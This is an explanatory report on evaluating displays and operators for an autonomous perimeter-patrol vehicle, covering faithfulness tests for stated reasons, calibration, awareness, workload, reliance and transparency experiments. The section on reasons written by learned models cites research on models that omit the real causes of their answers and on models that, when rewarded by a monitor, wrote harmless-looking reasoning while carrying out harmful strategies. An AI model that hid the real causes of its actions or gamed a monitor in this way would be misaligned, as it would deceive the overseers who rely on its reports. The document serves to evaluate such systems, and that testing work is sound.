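Even a complete log doesn't prove that the reason displayed for an action is true. The most direct test is to change the stated cause and see whether the action changes. If the display shows a moving heat source as the reason for a detour, testers can replay the scene with the heat source edited out of the thermal images. If the vehicle still makes the detour, it was probably responding to something else.

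If a fence alarm and a heat source would each be enough to cause the detour, removing only one changes nothing, so testers should also remove both together. They should remove an irrelevant object too, to check whether the editing itself affects the software. Each edit must remove both the object and any traces of it, such as a person's shadow, because the vehicle may still react to those traces.

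Testers can also introduce a known fault, such as a covered camera, a frozen position reading or a cut radio link, and check that the display shows the right fault on the right vehicle in time for the operator to act. The Department of Defense recommends a similar method, failure path testing, which checks a system's error messages, logs and recovery when something goes wrong. Testers also need some runs without faults, because a display that always showed "camera fault" would pass every test with a covered camera.

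In addition to breaking parts, testers should introduce errors that leave the equipment working, such as making an object's classification switch every half-second, and check whether the display gives any sign that the classification is uncertain. The Uber car reported no sensor or system failures on the night of the crash, so a display limited to equipment faults would have shown nothing wrong.

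### Checking displayed confidence

A displayed confidence is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate. Suppose the patrol software classifies 500 detections as people and gives each one a confidence, and the testers know which ones really were people.

| Displayed confidence | Detections | Actually people | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% |
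| 85% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 95% | 100 | 78 | 78% |

Chance could easily explain the small gaps at 55% and 70%, but not the gap at 95%, where the true rate is plausibly between about 69% and 85%. An operator who allowed challenges at 95% without looking at the picture would expect 5 mistakes in 100 but make 22.

A common summary is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections. Here it is 8.4 percentage points. A single average is convenient for a requirement, but it doesn't show that the largest errors are at high confidence, where an operator has least reason to check. A requirement could set a separate limit for that range.

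The display could also pass a calibration test without being useful. In this trial 70% of the detections were people, so a display that showed "70%" every time would match the overall success rate but wouldn't help the operator decide which detections to check. Testers therefore also need to measure whether the display shows higher confidence for people than for animals.

Confidence levels that are well calibrated in a trial may not be in service, because testers plant people in the trial and so raise their share of the detections. Suppose that in service only 100 of every 1,000 such detections are people, and the software assigns confidence to people and animals as it did in the trial. It would give 95% confidence to about 22 of the people and 132 of the 900 animals, so only 14% of the detections with that label would be people. Testers should recalculate the table for the mix they expect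 in service, and separately for conditions such as frost or heavy rain.

### Reasons written by learned models

Some newer systems write their reasons in ordinary language. A driving model of this kind takes in camera images, writes a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" and then produces a path for the car. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) applied the change test to four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

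In one experiment, the researchers kept the images the same and altered the written reason, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They measured how much more this moved the car's path than a harmless paraphrase did, and compared the difference with the effect of blanking the cameras. The largest effect of any change in meaning, in the model Alpamayo-1.5, was 19% of the camera effect. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, responded much more to deleting the text or replacing it with filler than to changing its meaning. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect 19% as large may still matter on the road, but an engineer couldn't assume that the written reason controls the car.

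They also checked whether the unaltered reasons described the paths correctly. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, the path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than guessing. The measure is crude, because a car that nudges left round a truck and then follows a right-hand bend counts as contradicting its stated reason. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's text described its path poorly, although its path responded most to changes in the text's meaning. AutoVLA's text described its path well, but changes in meaning mostly didn't affect the path. AutoVLA's text might therefore help an operator predict a turn without showing an investigator what caused it, so testers have to check prediction and cause separately.

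Manalu and colleagues also removed objects that the models had named as reasons. The new text consistently stopped mentioning them, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new text. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about which objects in a scene affect the car. The best answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not produce measurably better paths when the scene changed. With so few models, only a correlation above about 0.55 would have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

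Research on language models in general is more extensive. In much of it, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a suggestion that the answer is C, and look at cases where the hint changes the model's answer. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out a cause of the answer. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with publicly available parameters and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

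The newer results are generally better, but the exact figures depend on what researchers count as a mention. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Using a simple keyword search, he also found that models mentioned hints in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. An operator who sees only the final answer may miss a cause that is in the log.

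According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but models can also keep writing reasons long after they have settled on an answer. If this also applies to patrol software, the reasons it gives for easy, routine decisions may be the least reliable, so testers should include those decisions as well as difficult ones.

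In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that engineers shouldn't treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. One example is a model that added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate answer, while its written reasoning described the school method of carrying digits. In their survey of papers that used written reasoning, 14 of the 37 on autonomous robots relied on it as an account of how the model worked.

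No single test can establish whether such an account is true. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may include every hint and still omit other causes of its answer. If researchers delete a step from the reasoning, the answer may change because the edited text is unlike anything the model would generate, not because the step mattered. Methods that examine the model's internal activity can find causes that never appear in the text, but the more detailed methods are hard to apply to large models.

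Developers can also train models to pass these tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, suggests using a version of the change test in training, which might produce more truthful reasons. But Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while carrying out harmful strategies. Testers should therefore withhold some of their altered scenes from the developer.

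### When a false reason is worse than none

Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign. The car's written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who believe the text will look for a detection fault and may spend weeks improving sensors that worked. Without the text, they would have to start from the data, which would show that the car had detected something.

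The same can happen during a patrol. If a vehicle leaves the fence without giving a reason, the operator knows its movement is unexplained and can open the camera view. But if the screen shows "Moving heat source", the operator may feel no need to look, even if the vehicle has actually lost its position. Sparrow and colleagues warn that poorly designed explanations can obstruct understanding and lead to worse decisions. Experiments are needed to measure how often operators accept a false reason.

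A false reason can also look like extra evidence. Suppose the software mistakes a fox for a person and displays the reason "walking upright along the fence". The operator may count the classification and the reason as two separate signs of an intruder. If the software wrote the reason to fit the classification, the operator has only the mistaken classification to go on.

Barez and colleagues still support using written reasons for communication and monitoring, and a sentence that reliably predicts the next turn helps an operator even if it didn't cause the turn. But a reason that fails the change test shouldn't appear on the display as the cause of an action. The patrol display could instead show the thermal picture, the planned route and the vehicle's estimate of its own position error. An operator who saw that error growing would have a reason to doubt the detour.

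## Measuring what operators know, predict and accept

An accurate display is only useful if the operator takes in what it shows, so the next step is to test people. On the night patrol, testers need to know whether the operator noticed a vehicle leaving the fence, could predict what it would do next and had attention to spare. They also need to know whether the operator relied on the software only when it was right. Each of these questions needs its own measure, and several popular measures can make a bad interface look good.

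### Situation awareness

Testers can measure situation awareness by stopping the scenario without warning, blanking the screens and questioning the operator. They then score the answers against what was happening when the scenario stopped. Mica Endsley introduced this method in 1988 as the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Most of the field uses her account of situation awareness, which divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. On the patrol, testers might ask which vehicle has left its route, what prompted the detour and when the vehicle will be back at the fence. *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024) asked nuclear plant operators about the approximate range of pressures and temperatures, the status of the coolant system and the location of the fault.

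*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and 38 measurement tools. It recommends SAGAT if testers follow the published procedure. Operators first get three to five practice trials. Testers then freeze each scenario at least two or three times, at random moments 3 to 6 minutes apart, and never in the first 3 minutes. Each freeze lasts no more than 2 minutes and includes 10 to 15 questions. The timing is random because operators who expect a quiz can memorise the screen just beforehand.

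Researchers often change the procedure for convenience. In the command-staff exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, the quiz appeared on participants' monitors at two fixed times each day, so they could have prepared for it. The experiment in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) asked three questions about each ground vehicle, five times a trial, and combined the answers into one score out of 30. Moens and colleagues advise against combining scores in this way. For example, operators might answer 90% of perception questions and 30% of projection questions correctly with one display, and 60% of each with another. Both displays average 60%, but operators using the first are much worse at predicting what will happen next.

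In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), testers ask one question at a time without pausing the task or turning off the displays, and record how long the operator takes to answer and whether the answer is right. This suits trials that nobody can safely pause, and operators get credit for knowing where to find a fact even if they have not memorised it. But operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so testers may miss the moments when operators are least aware. A slow answer may also mean that the operator was busy rather than unaware.

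Endsley's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (2021) compared the two methods using 243 studies. The table gives the main results, with details from Moens and colleagues.

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies where the measure detected an expected difference | 94% (85.5% if studies that departed from the procedure count too) | 64% |
| Studies where taking the measure harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

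SAGAT looks clearly better, and Moens and colleagues found no support for the worry that it mainly tests working memory. However, the evidence they cite for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. The questions may also change operators' awareness. An operator who has just answered a question about the third vehicle's battery will probably watch that battery more closely, so testers should also run some scenarios without freezes.

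A stronger objection to the claim that awareness scores predict performance is that Endsley averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reanalysed 38 of the papers using all 241 reported correlations, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Endsley also gave a study full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was positive and significant. A typical paper had 24 participants and three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29 and the three results are independent, such a paper has about an 80% chance of getting full marks. Even if awareness has no relation to performance, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%.

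A correlation of 0.29 means that awareness accounts for about 8% of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association. Awareness scores are useful for finding out what information a display fails to convey, but a higher score doesn't show that the team will catch more intruders.

Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier, and the usual questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). After the trial, operators rate ten items, which testers group into understanding (U), demand on attention (D) and supply of attention (S). *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) gives the formula:

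SART = U − (D − S)

An operator with U = 24, D = 21 and S = 20 scores 23, and so does an operator with U = 15, D = 9 and S = 17, who understood much less but had an easier shift. The score therefore depends partly on workload. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), people who assisted automated vehicles remotely gave lower SART ratings when they had a harder second task, but the driving scenario made no significant difference. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) also cites evidence that parts of SART overlap with perceived workload.

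A more basic problem with self-ratings is that people don't know what they have missed. An operator who missed an intruder may still rate their awareness as excellent. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues describe found no significant correlation between SART and the question-based methods. In *Will You Be Aware?* (2025), researchers judged whether 30 users of augmented reality had good or poor awareness in 60 incidents, and the users' own ratings correlated only 0.26 with those judgments. A self-rating is better evidence of confidence than of awareness. Confidence is still useful to measure, because an operator who is confident and wrong is less likely to check.

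Eye tracking records where an operator looks without interrupting the task. Of ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. Eye tracking can show that an operator never looked at a warning, but an operator can look at a warning and still misunderstand it.

### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a trial, operators rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Testers usually average the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to those that matter most in the task. Wojton and colleagues also list a single-question scale from the Air Force Flight Test Center and describe it as validated. It is short enough for operators to answer several times during a shift.

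The timing of workload ratings matters because an average can hide the dangerous part of a shift. If an operator's workload is 20 out of 100 for 55 minutes and 95 for 5 minutes, the average is about 26, even though the operator may have missed two alerts in those 5 minutes. A low rating can also come from an operator who has stopped paying attention, so testers should read it alongside the awareness results.

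A secondary task measures spare attention directly. The operator might have to press a key whenever a tone sounds, and slower or missed responses suggest that the patrol is taking up more attention. This can reveal a busy minute that a questionnaire would miss. But the tones add work, and a conscientious operator may neglect the patrol to answer them. Testers should tell operators which task takes priority and repeat some trials without the tones to check whether they affect patrol performance.

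Testers can record heart rate, pupil size and brain activity continuously without questioning the operator, but it is hard to tell what a change means. Moens and colleagues report that in two of three studies, heart rates were higher with displays associated with better awareness. Heart rate also varies with workload, so a rise could be a good or a bad sign. Pupils respond to light as well as effort, and heart rate may not settle during a short task. These signals are most useful for showing when something changed, so that testers can check the recording to find out what it was.

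### Why stated trust is a poor guide to reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is what the person does. Testers can measure trust in seconds by asking operators how far they agree with a statement such as "I can trust the system", but the answer doesn't show whether they will accept the system's output.

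Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured people's trust in an automated aid and their willingness to switch to its answer. In an online experiment, participants judged whether an image had more blue or more orange squares, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Among the 80 participants analysed, average trust stayed flat in both groups, but willingness to switch to the aid's answer rose and fell with its reliability.

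The change in behaviour was modest, with fitted trends showing a rise of about 10 percentage points in one group and a fall of about 15 in the other, although reliability changed by 50 points. The difference between the trends was significant, but neither trend was significant by itself. The participants were also paid online workers sorting coloured squares, with far less at stake than a guard. But the result fits the wider evidence that trust and reliance are separate. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found quite a low average correlation across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, better reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Trust therefore changed more than behaviour in the review but less than behaviour in Holland's experiment, so testers can't correct for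 the gap with a fixed conversion.

Operators' use of automation depends on more than their trust in it. They also compare the machine with themselves. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found that people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Perceived workload also affected their choice. An operator handling three alerts may accept an output they distrust because they have no time to check it. Another may trust the software completely but check every output because the rules require it. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, harder tasks may lead people to rely on the software more because they find the task difficult, or less because the software's mistakes become obvious.

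The behaviour that testers should count depends on the system. For a car that drives itself under certain conditions, *How Can I Trust You?* describes reliance as switching the automation on and watching the road less. For a warning system, Patton separates acting on an alert from staying put when there is none. False alarms discourage people from acting on alerts, and missed events make them less willing to depend on silence. A patrol operator might ignore half the alerts but still assume that nobody is at the fence when the screen is quiet, so testers need to score both how operators respond to alerts and how far they rely on silence.

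### Scoring right and wrong outputs separately

Suppose the patrol software classifies 160 of 200 detections correctly, and testers compare two displays. Operators accept an output by acting on it at once, or reject it by opening the camera view and deciding for themselves. Their own decisions sometimes match the software's answer, and are correct in 75% of the cases they reject.

| | Display A | Display B |
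|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, out of 160 | 152 (95%) | 144 (90%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 40 | 24 (60%) | 12 (30%) |
| All outputs accepted, out of 200 | 176 (88%) | 156 (78%) |
| Outputs rejected | 24 | 44 |
| Right decisions after rejecting | 18 | 33 |
| Team's right decisions, out of 200 | 170 (85%) | 177 (88.5%) |

Operators accept more outputs with display A, but many of the extra outputs they accept are wrong. A tester who looked only at overall acceptance would miss this and might recommend display A. The machine alone scores 80%, and operators improve on that score with both displays, but more with display B.

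Signal detection theory gives a measure of how well operators tell right outputs from wrong ones, whatever their general willingness to accept:

d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.645. Display A gives 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39, and display B gives 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.81. An operator who accepts every output, or who decides by tossing a coin, has a d′ of zero.

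The d′ measure distinguishes the effect of a better display from that of a more cautious operator. Suppose the testers told people using display A to be more careful, and they then accepted 90% of correct outputs, the same share as with display B. If their d′ stayed at 1.39, they would still accept about 46% of wrong outputs, compared with 30% with display B. But d′ assumes that operators' impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves with the same spread. It also becomes infinite if operators accept all the correct outputs or none of the wrong ones, so small trials need a correction.

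A higher d′ doesn't guarantee better team performance. If operators were right in fewer than 40% of the cases they rejected, the team would do better with display A, because display B leaves operators more cases to decide. Below about 36%, the team using display B would do worse than the machine alone, which Patton notes often happens. Checking also takes longer with display B. If each check takes 20 seconds, operators spend nearly 15 minutes checking with display B and 8 with display A.

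Testers should also report how often operators accept each kind of wrong output, and set a limit for the more dangerous kind. For example, an operator who accepts a "fox" label on an intruder lets someone through the fence, which is more dangerous than accepting an "intruder" label on a fox.

These figures are less certain than they look because only 40 outputs were wrong. Even if all 40 count as independent evidence for each display, the true difference in how often operators accept wrong outputs, measured at 30 points, could plausibly be from about 9 to 51 points. More accurate software would make the difference harder to measure, because software that was right 98% of the time would produce only four wrong outputs in 200 cases. Testers can plant more errors, but operators who see unusually many may become more suspicious than they would be in service.

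It can also be hard to tell whether an operator accepted an output or had already reached the same answer. Holland and colleagues asked participants for their own answer first, then counted how often they switched when the aid disagreed. This isolates the aid's influence, but it makes people do the whole task before they get any help, which a patrol operator would rarely do. The measure also counted switches regardless of whether the aid was right, so testers who use it need to count switches towards right and wrong advice separately.

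### A direct test of predictability

Testers can measure predictability by stopping the scenario and asking the operator for the probability of each action the vehicle might take next. They then let the scenario continue and compare the forecast with what the vehicle does. This method is similar to SAGAT's questions about projection, but it concerns the vehicle's own behaviour and also records how sure the operator is.

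The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, turns the forecasts into a number. For each possible action, testers subtract 1 from the forecast probability if the action happened and 0 if it didn't, and square the result. They add these squares for each stop and average over all N stops:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty about the wrong action scores 2. In the table, two operators forecast the same four stops. Each forecast gives the probabilities of continuing along the fence, making a detour, stopping and returning to base, in that order.

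| What the vehicle did | First operator's forecast (%) | Score | Second operator's forecast (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 70, 20, 5, 5 | 0.135 |
| Made a detour | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 55, 35, 5, 5 | 0.730 |
| Stopped | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 0 | 10, 10, 70, 10 | 0.120 |
| Returned | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 20, 10, 10, 60 | 0.220 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.30 |

The action that each operator rated most likely was correct in three cases out of four, so they would get the same mark on a multiple-choice test. The second operator has the better Brier score, having thought a detour was quite possible, and might have been ready for it. The first operator was certain that the vehicle would stay at the fence and so had no reason to watch for a detour.

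Operators can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Suppose an operator believes that a vehicle has a 70% chance of continuing and a 30% chance of stopping. Reporting those figures gives an expected score of 0.42. Claiming to be certain that the vehicle will continue gives 0.60, which is worse.

Whether a score is good depends on how common each action is in the test scenes. If the four actions are equally common, an operator who always answers 25% for each scores 0.75. But if the vehicle continues in 80% of the scenes, makes a detour in 10%, and stops or returns in 5% each, an operator who always answers with those percentages scores about 0.35. A score of 0.30 would therefore be good in the first test but only slightly better than repeating the percentages in the second.

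The vehicle also limits the score. If its software chooses at random between two equally likely routes, even an operator who understands the software perfectly will average 0.5. Testers can rerun a scene several times to see how much the vehicle's behaviour varies, which helps them decide whether to change the display or the software.

People need practice giving probabilities, and four stops are far too few for a real test. Pausing the scenario also prompts operators to think ahead, which they may not do during a busy shift. A good score shows only that they can predict the vehicle's behavior when asked, so testers should also check whether operators act on their predictions, for example by moving a camera before the vehicle leaves the fence.

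### Communication and the team as a whole

Message logs let testers measure how soon people pass on information, how accurate it is and how often somebody has to ask for it. As with the synthetic pilot, the number of messages doesn't show how well a team works together. Wojton and colleagues cite evidence that intervening in a teammate's work helps up to a point and then harms performance. Testers should therefore check whether the information reached the person who needed it in time. The command-staff exercise combined awareness quizzes with an analysis of who shared information with whom, which lets testers check whether people who received more information also knew more.

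Team averages can also mislead. Two patrol operators who each watch different vehicles may have little knowledge in common but together know everything they need. Moens and colleagues distinguish this combined awareness from shared awareness, the part team members have in common. Shared awareness matters most for facts that both operators need, such as who is responsible for a third vehicle. One overloaded person can hold up the whole team even if the average workload is low.

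In *Interaction Metrics and Models for Next Generation Combat Vehicle Concepts* (2020), Huang, Cooke and colleagues proposed measuring a team's awareness, trust, workload and resilience mainly through its interactions. They had no access to the robotic combat vehicles or to experienced crews, and said the measures still needed empirical tests.

Wojton and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses offer a framework for choosing among such measures. It separates capability (what a team can do before the test), interaction (how it works during the test) and performance (what it achieves), and applies each to the team, the human and the machine. The table gives some of their measures.

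| | Team | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Clear roles, compatible knowledge of the mission | Training, mental model of the machine | Sensors, knowledge of the mission |
| Interaction | Accuracy of information passed between members, transfer of workload | Situation awareness, trust, workload | Situation awareness, monitoring of threats |
| Performance | Task success, time taken | Errors, reliance | Errors, time taken |

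The framework helps testers trace a bad result to the machine, the operator or the exchange between them. It also puts trust under interaction and reliance under performance, which should discourage testers from substituting one for the other. But it lists dozens of measures, including the operator's intelligence and decisiveness, so testers still have to choose which few to collect. It gives definitions and references for the measures but no pass marks.

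The Department of Defense's 2025 list is shorter. It covers clear roles and control, situation awareness, and communication and collaboration, and recommends checking whether performance stays stable when operators are stressed, tired or busy. Its suggested measures of collaboration include accuracy, response time and how well the result meets the commander's intent. The guidebook calls for standardised measures of awareness and role clarity, but its list names no scale. It warns that the methods assume people's responses are predictable and generalise to other people and situations, which may not hold under stress. It also warns that validating measures of awareness, role clarity and trust takes significant investment.

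The department also advises fitting the test to the operator's role in each decision. The patrol vehicle waits for a person before challenging an intruder, so testers could mainly measure how often operators accept right and wrong classifications. During route planning, the operator watches and can intervene, so testers would do better to ask operators to predict what the vehicle will do next and record whether they respond to a bad route in time.

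## Running experiments on what the interface shows

Testers can find out which part of a display needs to change by giving operators different versions of it and comparing the results. Measures of awareness and reliance can show that operators misjudge a vehicle, but not which part of the display to change. Published experiments suggest that more information about a system's reasoning helps people accept good advice, usually without adding to their workload. The evidence that it helps people reject bad advice is much weaker.

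### Designing the comparison

Suppose the patrol's engineers want to know whether operators handle alerts better when they can see what prompted each one. Version A of the display shows the software's classification and the vehicle's route, and version B adds the thermal picture. The versions should differ in only one layer of information. If version B also had larger text and a confidence figure, the engineers couldn't tell from a better score which change to keep.

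Experimenters usually add information one layer at a time, keeping the earlier layers in place. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, all of which compared less information with progressively more. This design shows what a layer adds to the ones beneath it, but not whether it would work without them. To test both the thermal picture and a forecast of how long the fence will go unwatched, the engineers need four versions of the interface, with neither, the picture alone, the forecast alone, and both. They might find that the forecast alone helps operators as much as the two together, and that they can leave the picture off a crowded screen.

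The scenarios must include cases where the software is wrong. If it is always right, the best strategy is to accept all its advice, and the most persuasive display will score best. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which students chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. Software called the Recommender advised them which to choose. In 20% of missions its advice was wrong because it had overlooked something that affected a vehicle, such as rain on the route, or miscalculated the effect. In a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the software made the same kind of error, but too small to change the answer. Without these harmless errors, participants could have rejected the advice at the first sign of a mistake, without working out whether it mattered.

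Each participant completed 50 missions with each display, with about 40 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones per display. If 73 people reject 70% of wrong advice, chance alone makes the difference between two displays uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. For right advice that people accept 90% of the time, the uncertainty is only about 1.5 points. Such an experiment could easily detect a small improvement in accepting good advice but miss an equally small change in rejecting bad advice. Doubling the number of wrong cases would reduce the uncertainty for wrong advice to a little over 3 points.

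In their second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues used the three displays in all six possible orders so that practice would not favour any one display. They also rotated three matched sets of missions between the displays, so that no display always came with the easiest missions. Even with these precautions, a patrol operator who has used the thermal pictures may remember what a fox looks like and do better afterwards without them, which would make the pictures seem less useful than they are. Testers can check for this by comparing results from only the first display each operator used, although that leaves far less data for each display.

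Participants need enough training for their scores to level off. The students watched a 25-minute presentation and completed 20 practice missions, but they were still improving during the experiment. In the second experiment, people who used the more informative display first were no more accurate than people who used the basic one first. Among people who used one of these displays last, those with the more informative one were clearly better at telling right advice from wrong. This comparison involved only about 29 people per display and was one of several follow-up tests, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, a display could fail a short trial even though operators would find it useful after another hour.

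Naming the main outcome in advance guards against chance findings. Tatasciore and colleagues measured eight outcomes, including acceptance of right advice, rejection of wrong advice, decision time, workload and trust. If a display had no effect and the eight outcomes were unrelated, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would be about one in three. For the patrol, the main outcome could be the share of wrong classifications that operators accept, with separate limits on how many right ones they reject and how long they take.

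### Better decisions at no extra cost

Mercado and colleagues (2016) reported an influential result in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Earlier research had found that people performed better with more information but worked harder and responded more slowly, so this looked like an improvement without the usual drawbacks.

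The agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, so each participant had only three chances to reject bad advice at each level. An error rate of 37.5% is also far higher than most services would tolerate. All of the agent's errors came from missing outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander intended. A display that lists what the agent took into account should be very useful for catching such errors, because someone who knows the commander's wishes can see that the agent has ignored them. A patrol operator who knows that a path has flooded could use the display in the same way. The results may not apply to errors such as misreading a thermal picture, where the operator has no private knowledge to compare with the display and has to judge the picture again.

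The review by van de Merwe and colleagues found a similar overall pattern, which varied with the operator's job:

| Operator's job | Experiments | Awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | One experiment measured it, with conflicting results | No change | Mostly better decisions, but no consistent effect on speed |
| Supervise and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower, but higher in one experiment | Mostly better, but worse in one experiment |
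| Monitor only | 6 | Mostly unchanged, with some improvement | Mixed | Hardly measured |

The table counts results instead of averaging them because the experiments reported their statistics too unevenly for van de Merwe and colleagues to calculate an average effect. The samples ranged from 10 people to 176, and a finding of "no change" from ten people is weak evidence that nothing changed. Only five of the 17 experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. Much of the evidence that transparency improves decisions therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence about awareness.

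Some of the disagreements come from using different measures. Only one experiment on proposals measured awareness. With the transparent display, people did better when testers froze the task and questioned them, but they did not rate their own awareness higher. Workload rose in two experiments. People looked at the display for longer at a time in one, and rated physical demand higher in the other, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. Neither increase is necessarily a fault, because an operator has to look at a recommendation to check it.

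Response time is also ambiguous. Transparency made people faster in two of the experiments on proposals, slower in one, and neither faster nor slower in another. Fast responses are good if the operator has understood the proposal, but operators also respond quickly when they have stopped checking. Testers should therefore report times separately for right and wrong advice.

### The nuclear control-room experiments

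Most of these experiments used students or other members of the public. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) instead tested licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control systems.

The first two of their three experiments concerned automation of individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The researchers displayed the normally hidden automatic activity next to each component and added dedicated displays and spoken messages. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews using the transparent displays responded faster to problems, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported a lower workload. In the first experiment, the crews learned what equipment had failed but not why, and their self-rated awareness did not change. In the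 second, they also learned why, and their self-rated awareness rose. Telling crews why equipment failed may therefore have helped more than telling them only that it had, although self-ratings are weak evidence of what the crews knew.

In the third experiment, software took over the whole procedure for starting the plant from cold. Separate displays showed the step in progress, any alerts, and the software's past and current actions. Crews without these displays had to work out what was going on from readings such as temperature and pressure. The extra displays did not improve awareness or reduce workload, and crews using them detected fewer deviations in the plant and carried out fewer checks.

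The third experiment came closest to supervising an autonomous system, and it had the worst result of the three. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews struggled to monitor the plant and the software at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. But this experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it can't show which difference caused the worse result. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the principle to software that acts as an agent.

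The patrol's engineers could separate the two explanations by keeping the software the same and changing where the reason for a detour appears. One group of operators would see it beside the vehicle on the map, and another would see it on a second screen. If the map group noticed more intruders, the problem would be where the information appears, which is easier to fix than a limit on how much an operator can supervise.

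### When more information produces more agreement

The experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues are a more demanding test of whether transparency protects people from bad advice, because careful participants could find every error. The basic display showed how heavily the Recommender software weighted arrival time, fuel use and the risk of being spotted. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each, with a bar chart of every condition it had included and the size of each effect. If the software had left out rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart.

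In the first experiment, 73 participants accepted correct advice 92% of the time with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. The fuller display did not significantly increase how often they rejected wrong advice, and the average rejection rate was slightly lower. It also increased their bias towards agreeing with the software. In the second experiment, 88 participants again accepted more correct advice with the fuller display and made correct decisions faster, but how often they rejected wrong advice did not change significantly.

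Tatasciore and colleagues combined these two experiments with four earlier ones that used much the same task. Across the six, more transparency helped people tell right advice from wrong, made them faster and raised their trust. It also lowered workload in the experiments that could compare it. But people improved at telling right advice from wrong because they accepted right advice more often. They did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with advice in general.

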